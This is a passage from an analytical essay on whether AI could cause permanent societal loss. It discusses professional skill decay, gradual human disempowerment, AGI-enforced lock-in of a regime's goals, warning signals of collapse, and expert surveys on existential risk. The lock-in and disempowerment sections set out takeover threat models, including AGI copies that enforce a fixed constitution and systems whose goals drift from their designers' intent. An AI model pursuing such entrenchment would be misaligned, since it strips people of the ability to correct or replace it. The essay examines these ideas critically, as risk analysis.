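Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, tracked more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Italian developers' output dropped by around 50% in the first two business days after Italy banned ChatGPT, then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools for getting around the ban, so the recovery may not mean that developers had readjusted to working without ChatGPT.

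A year later, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) reported quite different results from more than 36,000 users. Less experienced Italian programmers wrote more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The dramatic early figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the ban's effect.

Neither version provides much evidence about decay, because ChatGPT had been public for only four months. Everyone who lost it had recently done the same work without it and could still use the books, colleagues and websites they had used before. The results therefore don't show what a ban would do after thirty years of dependence.

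### From a person to a profession

A person can relearn a skill if somebody can teach it, manuals or other records exist, and there is a reason to spend the time. A profession can lose all three within a generation, even if none of its members gets worse at the job.

In a hypothetical profession of 10,000 people with 40-year careers, 250 people join and 250 retire each year. If AI takes over the simple work that beginners used to do and employers stop hiring beginners, 5,000 practitioners will be left after 20 years and 2,500 after 30. Researchers who tested those 2,500, as Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors, might find no decline in their skills.

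Suppose training a successor takes five years of working alongside a practitioner. In year 30, half of the remaining 2,500 practitioners are at least five years from retirement. If each of them trained one person, there would be 1,250 successors by year 35, and if every successor then trained one person every five years, the profession could be back to 10,000 by year 50. But if training started in year 36, no practitioner would have enough time left to finish it. Restoring the jobs would then no longer restore the profession, which is a simple form of hysteresis.

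In this example, the last chance to start training a successor comes when the last beginner to have joined is as many years from retirement as the training takes. It would come sooner if the practitioners' skills were decaying, and later if retired people could return to teach. Records could also replace part of the training, as they do for crafts that hobbyists revive from old books.

It is uncertain how well they would replace it. In the follow-up by Schildt and colleagues, students who learned only from videos slowed by a median of 9.1 minutes over the year, compared with 3.9 minutes for those who learned from surgeons. The two groups had done about equally well just after the course. Schildt and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because the groups were small and all five students who dropped out had learned from videos. But the result fits the idea that a living teacher passes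 on something hard to record.

AI could do some of the teaching, as GPT Tutor and the guidance for trainee surgeons did. This would make the loss of human teachers much less final, but it would help less if people needed the skill in order to check the AI that taught them, since they might have learned its mistakes.

Demand may be the hardest of the three to restore. A beginner gains little by spending five years becoming as good as a cheap machine, even if society would benefit from having people who can do the work. Acemoglu and colleagues' model of knowledge collapse depends on a similar gap between private rewards and public needs.

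*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) provides some evidence from 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, between 2018 and 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower skill growth among most users, but not among those linked to two major international contests that test people without AI. Such contests might give people a reason to keep practicing. The paper also offers the explanation that people who let AI replace their practice don't qualify for them. If so, the contests may identify skilled people without helping more people become skilled.

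*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that research reviews on earlier technologies such as calculators mostly found no erosion of skill. But schools kept teaching and examining arithmetic after calculators arrived, so the teachers, the textbooks and the demand for the skill all survived. Calculators are a good precedent for AI only where institutions protect all three.

Data on whole occupations could in principle show whether this process has begun, but the most obvious measure, junior hiring, is hard to interpret. Employers also hire fewer beginners when borrowing is expensive or business is slow, and they may hire more again once they notice a shortage. Steady hiring would not prove that skills are being passed on either, because juniors who mostly approve an AI's work may never learn to do it themselves.

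*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a gap in the evidence that it calls the stock–formation gap. Data on how people use AI at work cover millions of users but mostly show them applying skills they already have. Experiments can show whether people are forming new skills, but only in small groups. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale, and current data could not show whether it is.

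As with the tax office, the loss of a profession's skills could be existential only if it happened in almost every country at about the same time, and if people needed those skills to keep civilization going or to change its course. None of these studies comes close to showing such a loss, but they also could not have detected one in its early stages.

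## Arguments from mechanism: would AI close the routes by which societies recover?

Societies that recovered from collapse or misrule usually had several advantages. Rulers needed ordinary people's labor and consent. Rival societies survived elsewhere and could send help or set an example. Leaders died, and the next generation often wanted something different. Many people held the knowledge needed to rebuild, so no single disaster could destroy it.

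No society has yet lost these conditions to AI, so researchers have to argue from mechanism, describing how one change would lead to the next.

### Rulers who no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues draw on Charles Tilly's argument that states became more responsive because they relied on their citizens. Rulers had reason to open schools when the economy needed skilled workers, and to extend political rights when the army recruited from the whole population. Even the autocrats of South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in education, which helped turn both countries into democracies two generations later. This history is the basis for the worry, summarized in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, that economies and states will serve people less well once AI makes human thinking unnecessary.

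If AI provided most of a government's tax revenue and security forces, people could lose their last resort for influencing it, the threat of revolt. Surveillance systems could also identify the organizers of a protest before it began.

Oil states give some idea of what happens when a government has a source of income besides taxing its citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose citizens are fairly well off by world standards. But comfortable citizens with little say in government are a closer match for relative disempowerment than impoverished ones. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and still is, which suggests that people can keep their influence if their institutions are strong before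 the money arrives. But all of these governments still need human soldiers and officials, so none of them shows what would happen if a government needed hardly anyone.

The same paper proposes that governments tax AI use early, while they still have a reason to care about their citizens. The tax could pay for a generous income for everyone, but it would also give governments money that doesn't depend on anyone's work. Redistribution would then solve the economic problem by making people depend on the state just when the state had less reason to respond to them, which Kulveit and colleagues call "shifting the burden".

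Some critics doubt that people would lose their economic power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* calls the economic argument "unconvincing as stated". It takes more seriously a version in which AI systems don't seek power but are somewhat misaligned, meaning their goals differ from what people want. People could own shares in AI companies and have AI advisers invest for them. They also have protections that don't depend on their usefulness. Retired people do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on pensions, partly because retired people vote and younger people expect to retire.

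These are good replies as long as courts enforce ownership and elections decide who governs. Kulveit and colleagues point to the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. People who live on dividends in an economy with no use for their work are also more exposed than workers in one respect, because they cannot fall back on a wage if a government seizes what they own.

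### Feedback between the economy, the state and culture

Losing influence in one area might not matter much if people could restore it through another. For example, governments can regulate companies, and public opinion can restrain governments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these links can also work against people.

Companies that replace workers with AI earn larger profits and can spend part of that money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. The government collects more of its revenue from those companies and fears falling behind rival states, so it relaxes its rules. People get more of their news, advice and companionship from AI, and handing decisions to it comes to seem normal, so voters and customers object less to further automation.

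The cultural link is the most speculative. Harmful ideologies have always needed human followers, so those that ruined their communities tended to disappear with them. AI systems could in principle keep such an ideology going among themselves. The nearest example is Sydney, an emotionally volatile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Even another company's model could reproduce the character after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues consider the actual harm small, and people did much of the spreading.

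Whether such a loop runs away depends on its strength. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence on a 100-point scale, and each loss causes a further loss 60% as large through its effects on the other areas. The losses total 10/(1 − 0.6), or 25 points. At 90% they total 100 points, and above 100% each loss is larger than the last until no influence is left. Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate this percentage.

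The opposition that Jedlička finds missing from their account would weaken the loop. If each loss caused a further loss of 110% but provoked opposition that won back 30%, the net further loss would be 80%, and people would lose 50 points instead of everything. Jedlička expects opposition to start early, because people respond to what they think AI will do. A rumor that a bank is failing can make it fail, and the expectation of very powerful AI could similarly upend politics before anyone builds it, which Jedlička calls a social singularity.

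Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance mostly to explain why it might fail. Conflict also doesn't always return a society to its earlier state. Jedlička includes lock-in among the social mechanisms that could shape the future and notes that a single catastrophe can permanently alter a society's course. Opposition makes an uninterrupted decline into disempowerment less likely, but a violent struggle over AI could itself cause a permanent loss.

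A feedback loop that magnifies losses should magnify gains too. If people won back some economic influence, they could use it to regain political influence, which would help them win back more economic influence. A loss is therefore permanent only if something other than the feedback itself stops the loop from running in reverse.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several ways AI might close these routes. People whose work nobody needs cannot usefully strike, and a state that can prevent unrest need not fear revolt. A country that restored human control on its own could fall behind countries that did not. People might not recognize the harm, since the economy could be growing throughout. Institutions that failed to meet basic human needs used to collapse eventually because they relied on people, but institutions that run on machines might continue.

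The argument about competition depends least on future technology, because firms and states already copy rivals they would prefer not to copy. Competition is also why Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. The more a limit holds back firms and governments, the more they gain by getting around it. The claim that a state could prevent every revolt depends much more on future technology, including machines that can replace most soldiers and police. Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene, although they say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

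### Rival societies that survive elsewhere

AI could deprive a society of outside help if it led one power to dominate the world or every country to adopt the same arrangement. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than the rest if AI causes technological progress to accelerate sharply, because even a small lead could soon become decisive. A power that governed the whole world would face none of the outside pressure that has often forced governments to change, and exiles would have nowhere to organize.

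MacAskill also describes a world in which rivals cannot conquer one another because defending territory has become much easier than attacking it. Castles and trenches favored defenders only until somebody invented a way around them. If defenders still had the advantage when there was nothing important left to invent, they might keep it forever, particularly if people had settled other star systems. This would hinder recovery because no foreign army could liberate a country from a machine-run dictatorship. But free societies would survive elsewhere, and people might still learn from them.

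Competition is a good reason to doubt that any one regime would last. Rulers who freeze their country's institutions give rivals a chance to overtake them, and Jedlička expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds and in different ways. If each of 20 countries had an independent 20% chance of keeping people in control, there would be about a 99% chance that at least one would succeed.

But competition also drives gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues quote MacInnes and others' argument that, among competing states, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". If a country that keeps people in charge grows by 2% a year, while a neighbor that delegates to AI starts with an economy of the same size and grows by 6%, the first country's economy will be about a seventh the size of its neighbor's after 50 years. It could still preserve skills and show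 that another way of life works, but it would have trouble defending itself or rescuing anyone else. Rivalry therefore protects much better against a single permanent regime than against people losing influence under every regime.

### Leaders and generations that never change

Death has ended many dictatorships and given new ideas a chance. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, could remove this limit on how long anyone's goals stay in force. They conclude that institutions built on AGI could pursue a chosen set of goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

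Under one definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. A locked-in society can therefore still change, since it might go through endless booms and busts without ever leaving that cycle.

MacAskill summarizes how a dominant government could use AGI to entrench a constitution. It would write the constitution, train an AGI to enforce it, and store copies of that AGI in many places. Police and military machines would obey the constitution and stop anyone from building machines that didn't obey it. As the working AGIs learned and changed, officials or machines would reload the original to check that the others still had the same goals.

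The claim about storage is well founded, because computers already protect data with copies and error checks. Suppose each of ten copies has a 1% chance of failing in any year, and engineers replace the failed ones at the end of the year. If failures are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is 1 in 10^20, so the chance of losing the information within a billion years is about 1 in 100 billion. But if a war or an act of sabotage has a one-in-a-million chance each year of destroying every copy, the information has a 37% chance of lasting a million years.

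It is much harder to make the world follow a goal than to store it. Lock-in of this kind needs several conditions to hold at once:

- AGI must exist and be able to do the work of officials, judges, soldiers and engineers.
- Its designers must be able to give it the intended goal and verify that later versions keep it.
- It must command enough force to defeat opponents at home, and nobody abroad can be strong enough to overthrow it.
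- The machines must survive disasters and be able to repair or replace themselves.
- The people in power must want lock-in and not change their minds before it is complete.

Two countries could also bind each other by treaty if each could verify that the other's machines would enforce it. Such a treaty would reduce the need for a single dominant power but make verification even more important.

Would-be dictators, like everyone else, do not yet know how to give an AI exactly the goal they intend. If they got it wrong, the AGI might lock in a different goal. Checking its behavior against the original goal may also be difficult. An AGI that never learns could misjudge situations that nobody foresaw, while one that keeps learning could drift away from what its designers intended.

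MacAskill describes other ways AI could prevent generational change. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind or train an AGI to imitate him, copies of him could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. Rulers might also design the preferences of their successors, most of whom MacAskill expects to be AI. Such a dictatorship would need little surveillance because its subjects would sincerely support it. Even without a dictator, people might use this ability to pass on the moral errors of their time, and some might alter their own minds so that they could never doubt a religion or a party.

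A government wouldn't need all of this technology at the start. If it could secure its power for 10 years, it might use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It could keep the government in power indefinitely only if the risk of losing power falls from one period to the next. A regime that faces a constant risk will almost certainly fall eventually, but one whose risk starts at 10% and halves each period has an 81% chance of lasting forever.

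As evidence that people would try to entrench their power, MacAskill cites many rulers who purged their opponents. Pope Innocent III's crusade killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of an unorthodox Christian sect, and the sect had vanished from Europe by 1350. Other examples show that such attempts often fail. Mary I had Protestants burned at the stake, but a few years later Elizabeth I was executing Catholics. MacAskill also lists Hungary among recent cases of successful entrenchment, but Hungarian voters have since removed that government. The examples are good evidence that rulers want to make their power permanent, but much weaker evidence that they could do so.

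Some proponents acknowledge these gaps. *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, a post on Cold Takes, calls the discussion of lock-in in the blog's own series on how AI could shape the very long run "pretty hand-wavy". The technical support it mentions is a set of informal notes by Riedel, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*. MacAskill is not confident that the relevant events will happen, but expects the variance in how valuable the future might be to shrink by about a third this century.

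Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi object to the idea of lock-in more fundamentally in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026). They compare large AI models to markets and bureaucracies, which reorganize relationships among people, and do not expect AGI to produce a bureaucracy without humans. If they are right, people would still interpret, bend and argue over an AI-enforced constitution. The comparison is a better fit for a system that helps officials draft rules than for one that carries out long tasks with little supervision. How strongly it counts against lock-in therefore depends on whether government still needs people to do its work.

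### Knowledge that moves from people to machines

A society whose skills are shared by millions of people can lose many of those people and carry on. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop acquiring some skills before AI can fully replace the workers who have them. Students who think machines will soon do all translation have little reason to spend years learning it, and firms have little reason to train them. The resulting shortage of translators makes AI more necessary.

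*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes the loss of human expertise as a growing debt. Organizations save money immediately, but AI's output hides that they are losing the people who could maintain the systems or correct their mistakes. The paper's clearest evidence comes from software, where AI-written code still depended heavily on human judgment and maintenance. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the end result as "irreversible entanglement", where people can't remove AI from essential infrastructure and markets without risking collapse, and no longer have the skills to take back control. It does not explain why people couldn't retrain first and then withdraw AI in stages.

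AI could also be the best aid to recovery any society has had. A single computer running a capable model could hold a great deal of medicine, farming and engineering, and answer questions from beginners who lack the expertise to find the answers in a library. This would help small populations avoid losing basic skills. AI could also adapt old designs to the materials survivors had and teach many people at once. The experiments with GPT Tutor suggest that it can teach without much of the harm to learning that comes from simply giving answers.

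AI could substantially raise a society's chance of recovering. In the earlier example of a race between recovery and closure, a society that needed 200 years on average to recover, and whose routes to recovery closed after 50 years on average, had a 20% chance of recovering. If AI made rebuilding four times as fast, the chance would be 50%. If stored knowledge also halved the rate of closure, it would be 67%.

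These benefits depend on the kind of disaster. Computers need electricity and spare parts, and very few factories can make advanced chips, so AI might be available only for the first years after a global collapse. Survivors would have to use those years to prepare, for instance by printing instructions they would need later. After a milder collapse that left some power stations and computers working, AI could help for much longer.

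Gradual disempowerment is a different problem because the knowledge would still exist and the machines would still work. People would need a reason to learn and a way to check what the AI taught them. AI systems from different developers could check one another, though they might share mistakes if trained on similar data. Kulveit and colleagues also propose AI delegates that would argue for people's interests, and better tools for forecasting and bargaining. These could improve a society's ability to correct itself if people controlled them. On present evidence, AI's ability to store and teach knowledge weakens the case for unrecoverable collapse more than it weakens the case for a lasting loss of self-correction.

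### How much time people would have

Slow change should give people more opportunities to notice a problem and reverse it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a normal technology, a category in which they include even technologies as transformative as electricity and the internet. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think society will transform only as fast as people and organizations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years.

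If the same is true of courts, armies and tax offices, power will pass to machines slowly and unevenly, and people will see some of the results before the change is complete. MacAskill instead expects AGI to drive explosive development, with society developing many of the relevant technologies within years or decades, so the future could go from open to largely settled quite suddenly.

This disagreement is partly about whether AI can do open-ended research without people. Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI has advanced rapidly on tasks whose results are easy to check, but they see a growing gap between its performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. That result applies only to the agents tested, and the researchers plan to repeat the tests with better models.

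Kapoor and colleagues do not rely on slowness alone. They regard institutions as an important source of stability but say they need serious reform. They also want a broad set of defenses, of which aligning AI models is only one, and consider societal resilience the most neglected. Resilience to slow harm could mean hospitals that regularly practice working without AI, public services with more than one supplier, and enough trained officials to take over a failing system. These measures would help whether the eventual problem was a cyberattack, a bad government or a shortage of skills, so nobody would have to predict it exactly.

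Slow adoption is a limited safeguard. An institution that takes twenty years to hand its decisions to AI may need another twenty to take them back, and may have lost its experienced staff by then. Many of the bottlenecks are also expensive, so firms and governments have reasons to remove them. Kapoor and colleagues themselves want to make drug testing faster. A rule requiring human approval can be both a delay worth removing and one of the last points at which a person can say no, so reformers have to judge which matters more in each case.

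### Which steps people have observed

Each argument for permanence starts from something that has happened and then depends on a forecast.

| Route to recovery | What people have observed | What the argument has to forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers need people | Governments with large oil revenues tend to be less accountable | AI replaces most workers, officials and soldiers |
| Rivals survive elsewhere | Firms and states follow successful competitors | One power dominates, or every country delegates and none can afford to stop |
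| Leaders die | Rulers try to entrench themselves, and computers preserve data very reliably | AGI keeps a chosen goal and can enforce it everywhere |
| Many people hold knowledge | Some people learn less when AI does their practice for them | Vital skills disappear worldwide and people cannot relearn them |

The argument about knowledge is the closest to current experience, and the one about immortal rulers is the furthest from it. But the observations in all four rows show only that a route could narrow. The claim that it would close permanently assumes either AI systems that do not yet exist or a degree of dependence that no society has reached.

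The risk of irrecoverable damage also depends heavily on whether a society needs all four routes to recover or only one. If each route has an independent 50% chance of closing, a society that needs only one would be unable to recover in about 6% of cases, while a society that needs all four would be unable to recover in about 94%.

Real societies are somewhere in between. Foreign teachers can replace lost knowledge, but a ruler's death may change little if the successor commands the same machines. One advance in AI could also close several routes together, even though a society that lost only one of them would still have other ways to recover. AI that could replace officials and soldiers in every country could probably also enforce a dead ruler's constitution, and people would have less reason to learn the skills they needed to resist it.

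## Judging irreversibility in advance: warning signals, forecasts and official tests

Proof that a society can no longer recover comes too late to act on, so people have to judge from incomplete evidence whether recovery is becoming impossible. They can look for statistical signs of an approaching threshold or ask experts for probabilities. Some laws and company policies already refer to irreversible harm.

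### Slower recovery as a warning

Some systems recover more and more slowly from small shocks as they approach a threshold, an effect known as critical slowing down. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, reviewed the evidence for it in systems as different as fish populations, financial markets and the climate. A simple model shows how it works:

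x(t+1) = φx(t) + noise.

Here x is how far the system is from its normal state, and φ is the fraction of that distance that remains one step later. Suppose x is a tax office's backlog and each step is a month. If φ is 0.5, the office clears 90% of a sudden backlog in about 3 months. If φ is 0.9, clearing that share takes about 22 months, and if φ reaches 1, the backlog never shrinks.

Researchers can rarely time a single recovery, because new shocks arrive before the old ones have faded. Instead, they look for two side effects of slower recovery, which are higher autocorrelation and higher variance. Autocorrelation measures how closely each observation resembles the one before it. In this model it equals φ, so it rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The variance equals σ²/(1 − φ²), where σ² is the variance of the noise. It rises roughly fourfold, from 1.33σ² to 5.26σ², although the shocks are no larger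 than before.

In a simulation of a harvested population, Scheffer and colleagues raised the maximum harvest rate from 1 to 2.6, close to the point of collapse. Autocorrelation rose from 0.76 to 0.90, and the standard deviation rose almost sixfold.

The method is attractive because it doesn't need a detailed model of the system. But slowing down can't show that a change will be irreversible. Scheffer and colleagues note that the same signals tend to appear before thresholds that are not catastrophic, where a small change in conditions has a large effect but reversing it restores the system. In *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation* (2016), Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues also say that the signals may come before either kind of change. At best, slowing down could warn that a society is about to change a great deal, and we would need other evidence to judge whether it could change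 back.

### Tests on past societies

*European Neolithic societies showed early warning signals of population collapse* (Downey, Haas and Shennan, 2016) looked for these signals in radiocarbon records. The records cover European populations between about 8,000 and 4,000 years ago, which grew rapidly after farming arrived and later collapsed. In seven of nine regions, autocorrelation and variance both rose before the collapse. The researchers ran simulations and found that sampling biases or dating errors were unlikely to explain the pattern.

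Seven out of nine is a good detection rate, but the value of a warning also depends on how often it appears when no collapse follows. Suppose the signal appears before 78% of collapses and in 40% of periods without one, and that one period in ten ends in collapse. Only about 18% of warnings would then be followed by a collapse. Phys.org's report on the study describes the signals as remarkably accurate at predicting which communities would collapse, but gives no false-alarm rate.

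*Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) used much more precise data. Tree rings can show the exact year a building's wood was cut, so the team could count the trees felled in the U.S. Southwest each year over eight centuries. Construction came in waves that ended in major changes to settlements, beliefs and styles of art. Autocorrelation rose before four of the five transformations, and the estimated probability of such a pattern arising by chance was 0.4%.

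The exception was the most drastic of the five transformations, when all the remaining farmers left the Four Corners region in the late 13th century. The signals beforehand were erratic. The data may have been too short and noisy, or this may have been a different kind of collapse, since it coincided with a severe climatic downturn and there is no reason to expect recoveries to slow before a sudden external shock. The signal appeared clearly only before the other four transformations, and people in the region started building again after each of those.

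Another approach is to ask whether states become more fragile with age. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, found that a premodern state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after it formed, then leveled off. They analyzed how long states lasted and did not test for slowing down. The sample covered 324 states over 5,000 years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, which quotes a co-author as saying that droughts and other disasters are often just triggers and that their effect depends on a society's internal condition. Samuel Arbesman's earlier analysis of 42 empires found that the risk was the same at every age.

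The most fragile states tend to end first, so the average risk should fall with age unless individual states are becoming weaker. This makes the observed rise more convincing evidence that states weaken as they age. The same sorting could explain some of the leveling off. But the end of a state is often much less severe than a collapse, since a conqueror may keep the state's officials and its farmers may hardly notice. The pattern is also an average, so it can't show whether a particular state is close to its end.

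### How often the signals are wrong

Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, measured both missed collapses and false alarms. They used three datasets: a simulated population under growing pressure, water fleas in a laboratory tank, and an Antarctic ice core. They fitted two models to each dataset, one of a stable system and one of a system approaching a threshold, and ran each model 500 times. They then tested how well a rise in variance could tell the two apart, and compared it with a test of which model fitted the data better.

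| Data | Observations | Collapses that rising variance detects, with 5% false alarms | Collapses that the model test detects, with 5% false alarms | False alarms if rising variance detects 90% of collapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% | 49% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5% | 34% | 81% |
| Ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% | 93% |

For the water fleas, rising variance was as common in stable systems as in those approaching a threshold, so it could not be used to tell them apart. The conditions favored the warning signal, because the simulated systems behaved just as the theory assumes. The model test made no errors on the ice core data, but it requires a reasonably good model of the threshold, and nobody has one for a society that depends on AI.

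Boettiger and Hastings also warn against the common practice of accepting many missed collapses to keep false alarms rare. If a missed collapse could be permanent, many false alarms may be worth tolerating, at least while responding to them takes few resources.

A system can cross some thresholds without warning. The theory assumes that conditions change slowly and steadily, but a sudden shock or rapid change can push a system over a threshold before any slowing is visible. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) point out in *Early warning signals* that slowing down can also occur without an abrupt shift.

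In the earlier model with hysteresis, the decay rate jumped, so capacity fell without a slow approach during which a warning signal could build up. If the decay rate had risen gradually instead, the time needed to recover from 90% of a small shock would have increased from 96 years at r/d = 2.5 to 215 years at r/d = 2.05, and it would take centuries of records to notice the difference.

Records about AI are far shorter than that. ChatGPT, for example, has been public for only about four years. Even with 20 yearly observations and a true φ of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval for φ would run from about 0.1 to 0.9, which covers both a healthy system and one near a threshold.

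Even much denser data may not be enough. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) tested the method on honeybee colonies. They asked whether a system has a suitable threshold, whether the available data can reveal the signal, and whether the signal separates systems that will collapse from those that won't. Bee colonies pass the first test, because in standard models a colony shrinks to nothing as more foragers die, and it recovers more slowly as it nears collapse. In simulations, however, detecting this slowdown took longer and more frequent records than beekeepers usually have. In real hives the signals were detectable, but they did little to distinguish colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A fall in average temperature was a slightly better predictor, but still a modest one.

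### What to measure when people depend on AI

Judging by the bee example, it makes sense to start with the simplest measure, which is how well people can do a job without AI and whether that level is falling. A hospital could record how many scans its doctors read correctly on days when the AI is off. This would probably reveal a serious decline sooner than a rise in autocorrelation would.

Recovery speed could still be informative if researchers create the shocks themselves. Scheffer and colleagues point out in their 2009 review that recovery from a small, deliberate disturbance can show how close a system is to a threshold, and that the disturbance can be too small to push the system over it. A hospital could switch off its AI for one day each month and measure how long it took to clear the resulting backlog without AI. If the time rose from 3 days to 22 over several years, the hospital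 would know it was becoming less resilient. It would also need to compare itself with hospitals that use less AI, since a general shortage of doctors could produce the same result.

Researchers could track the capacity for self-correction by timing how long corrections take. They could record when someone first reports that an AI system is making a certain kind of mistake, when people who don't work for its supplier confirm this, and when the mistake stops. A growing delay between the first report and independent confirmation would suggest that people were losing the ability to check the system, even if the supplier still repaired it quickly.

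These measures would miss some routes to permanent loss. In the earlier example of a profession that stops hiring beginners, the remaining practitioners might handle every outage perfectly until they retired, so officials would also need to count the people able to train successors. Tests of ordinary services would also not reveal a regime that kept its permanence secret.

Regularly updating the critical thresholds, as Kasirzadeh recommends, makes sense as people learn more about the risks, but it could hide a slow decline. If unaided performance fell by 3% a year and officials reset the baseline every year, they would never record a fall of more than 3%, yet 46% of the original performance would be gone after 20 years. A fixed baseline would show the full decline, even if officials changed the threshold for action.

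### What experts expect

Without long records, many people turn to expert judgment. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues. Some were asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question came in three versions, and each person saw only one:

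| Cause and deadline in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second probability should be no higher than the first, since losing control of advanced AI is only one way AI advances could cause the outcome. Naming a specific cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine, although chance could explain some of the difference. Only 15% of the invited researchers took part, and experts in building AI are not necessarily good at forecasting its effects on society.

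All three versions include the word "permanent", so comparing them can't show how much that word affects the answers. More recent surveys cover large harms whether or not they are permanent. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, letting them read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a panel's answers from May and June 2026.

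| Survey | What has to happen | Deadline | Must it be permanent? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | Yes | 5% (median) |
| Experts, late 2025 | Catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities, such as over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2030 | No | 21.5% (mean) |
| Experts, mid-2026 | An AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | No | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid (medians) |
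| Experts, mid-2026 | An AI event kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage | 2050 | No | 62% (median) |

The questions also differ in deadline, size of harm and assumptions about AI, and different people answered them, so it would be wrong to attribute the differences to permanence alone. To isolate the effect of permanence, researchers would have to ask similar groups the same question with and without the requirement that the harm be permanent.

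A forecaster with consistent beliefs should base her probability of permanent loss partly on how likely she thinks survivors are to recover. If she gives a 10% chance to an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, her probability of permanent loss by this route should be 0.5% if she thinks the survivors would have a 95% chance of recovering, and 5% if she thinks they would have a 50% chance. A forecasting question about deaths also leaves out most of gradual disempowerment.

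Saeri and colleagues used a severity scale that mixes permanent and temporary harms. Its top level includes a financial loss above $100 billion, which a single severe hurricane can cause, as well as "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". They concede in a footnote that lock-in might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. The experts thought the centralization of power had more than a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophic outcome even with practical precautions, but we can't tell how many of them were thinking of a permanent dictatorship.

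People can also interpret the same words differently. Suppose a researcher thinks AI has a 20% chance of severely disempowering humanity, and that people would eventually regain control in three quarters of those cases. His answer to the 2023 question should be 5% if "permanent" means forever, but he might say 20% if he takes it to mean several centuries. He would also have to decide whether humanity counts as disempowered if it willingly hands control to machines that continue to respect its values.

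Estimates of existential risk from AI can depend heavily on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events. A 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, also reports strong framing effects in expert surveys.

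Survey results also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% from people about to attend an event on the subject at Harvard, compared with 16.2% in the 2023 survey. The Harvard respondents had chosen to attend, answered more than two years later, and saw a slightly different question that included the word "unimpeded".

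*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models answered the 2023 question. Their answers add little independent evidence, because language models learn from what people write, including what they write about such surveys. Treating these answers as a second opinion would be the same mistake that lets errors grow in Qiu and colleagues' model of false beliefs.

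The reasons experts give for their forecasts may be more useful than the numbers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, both optimistic and pessimistic forecasters thought rapid progress would leave society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. Much of this disagreement is about whether societies would still be able to correct their mistakes.

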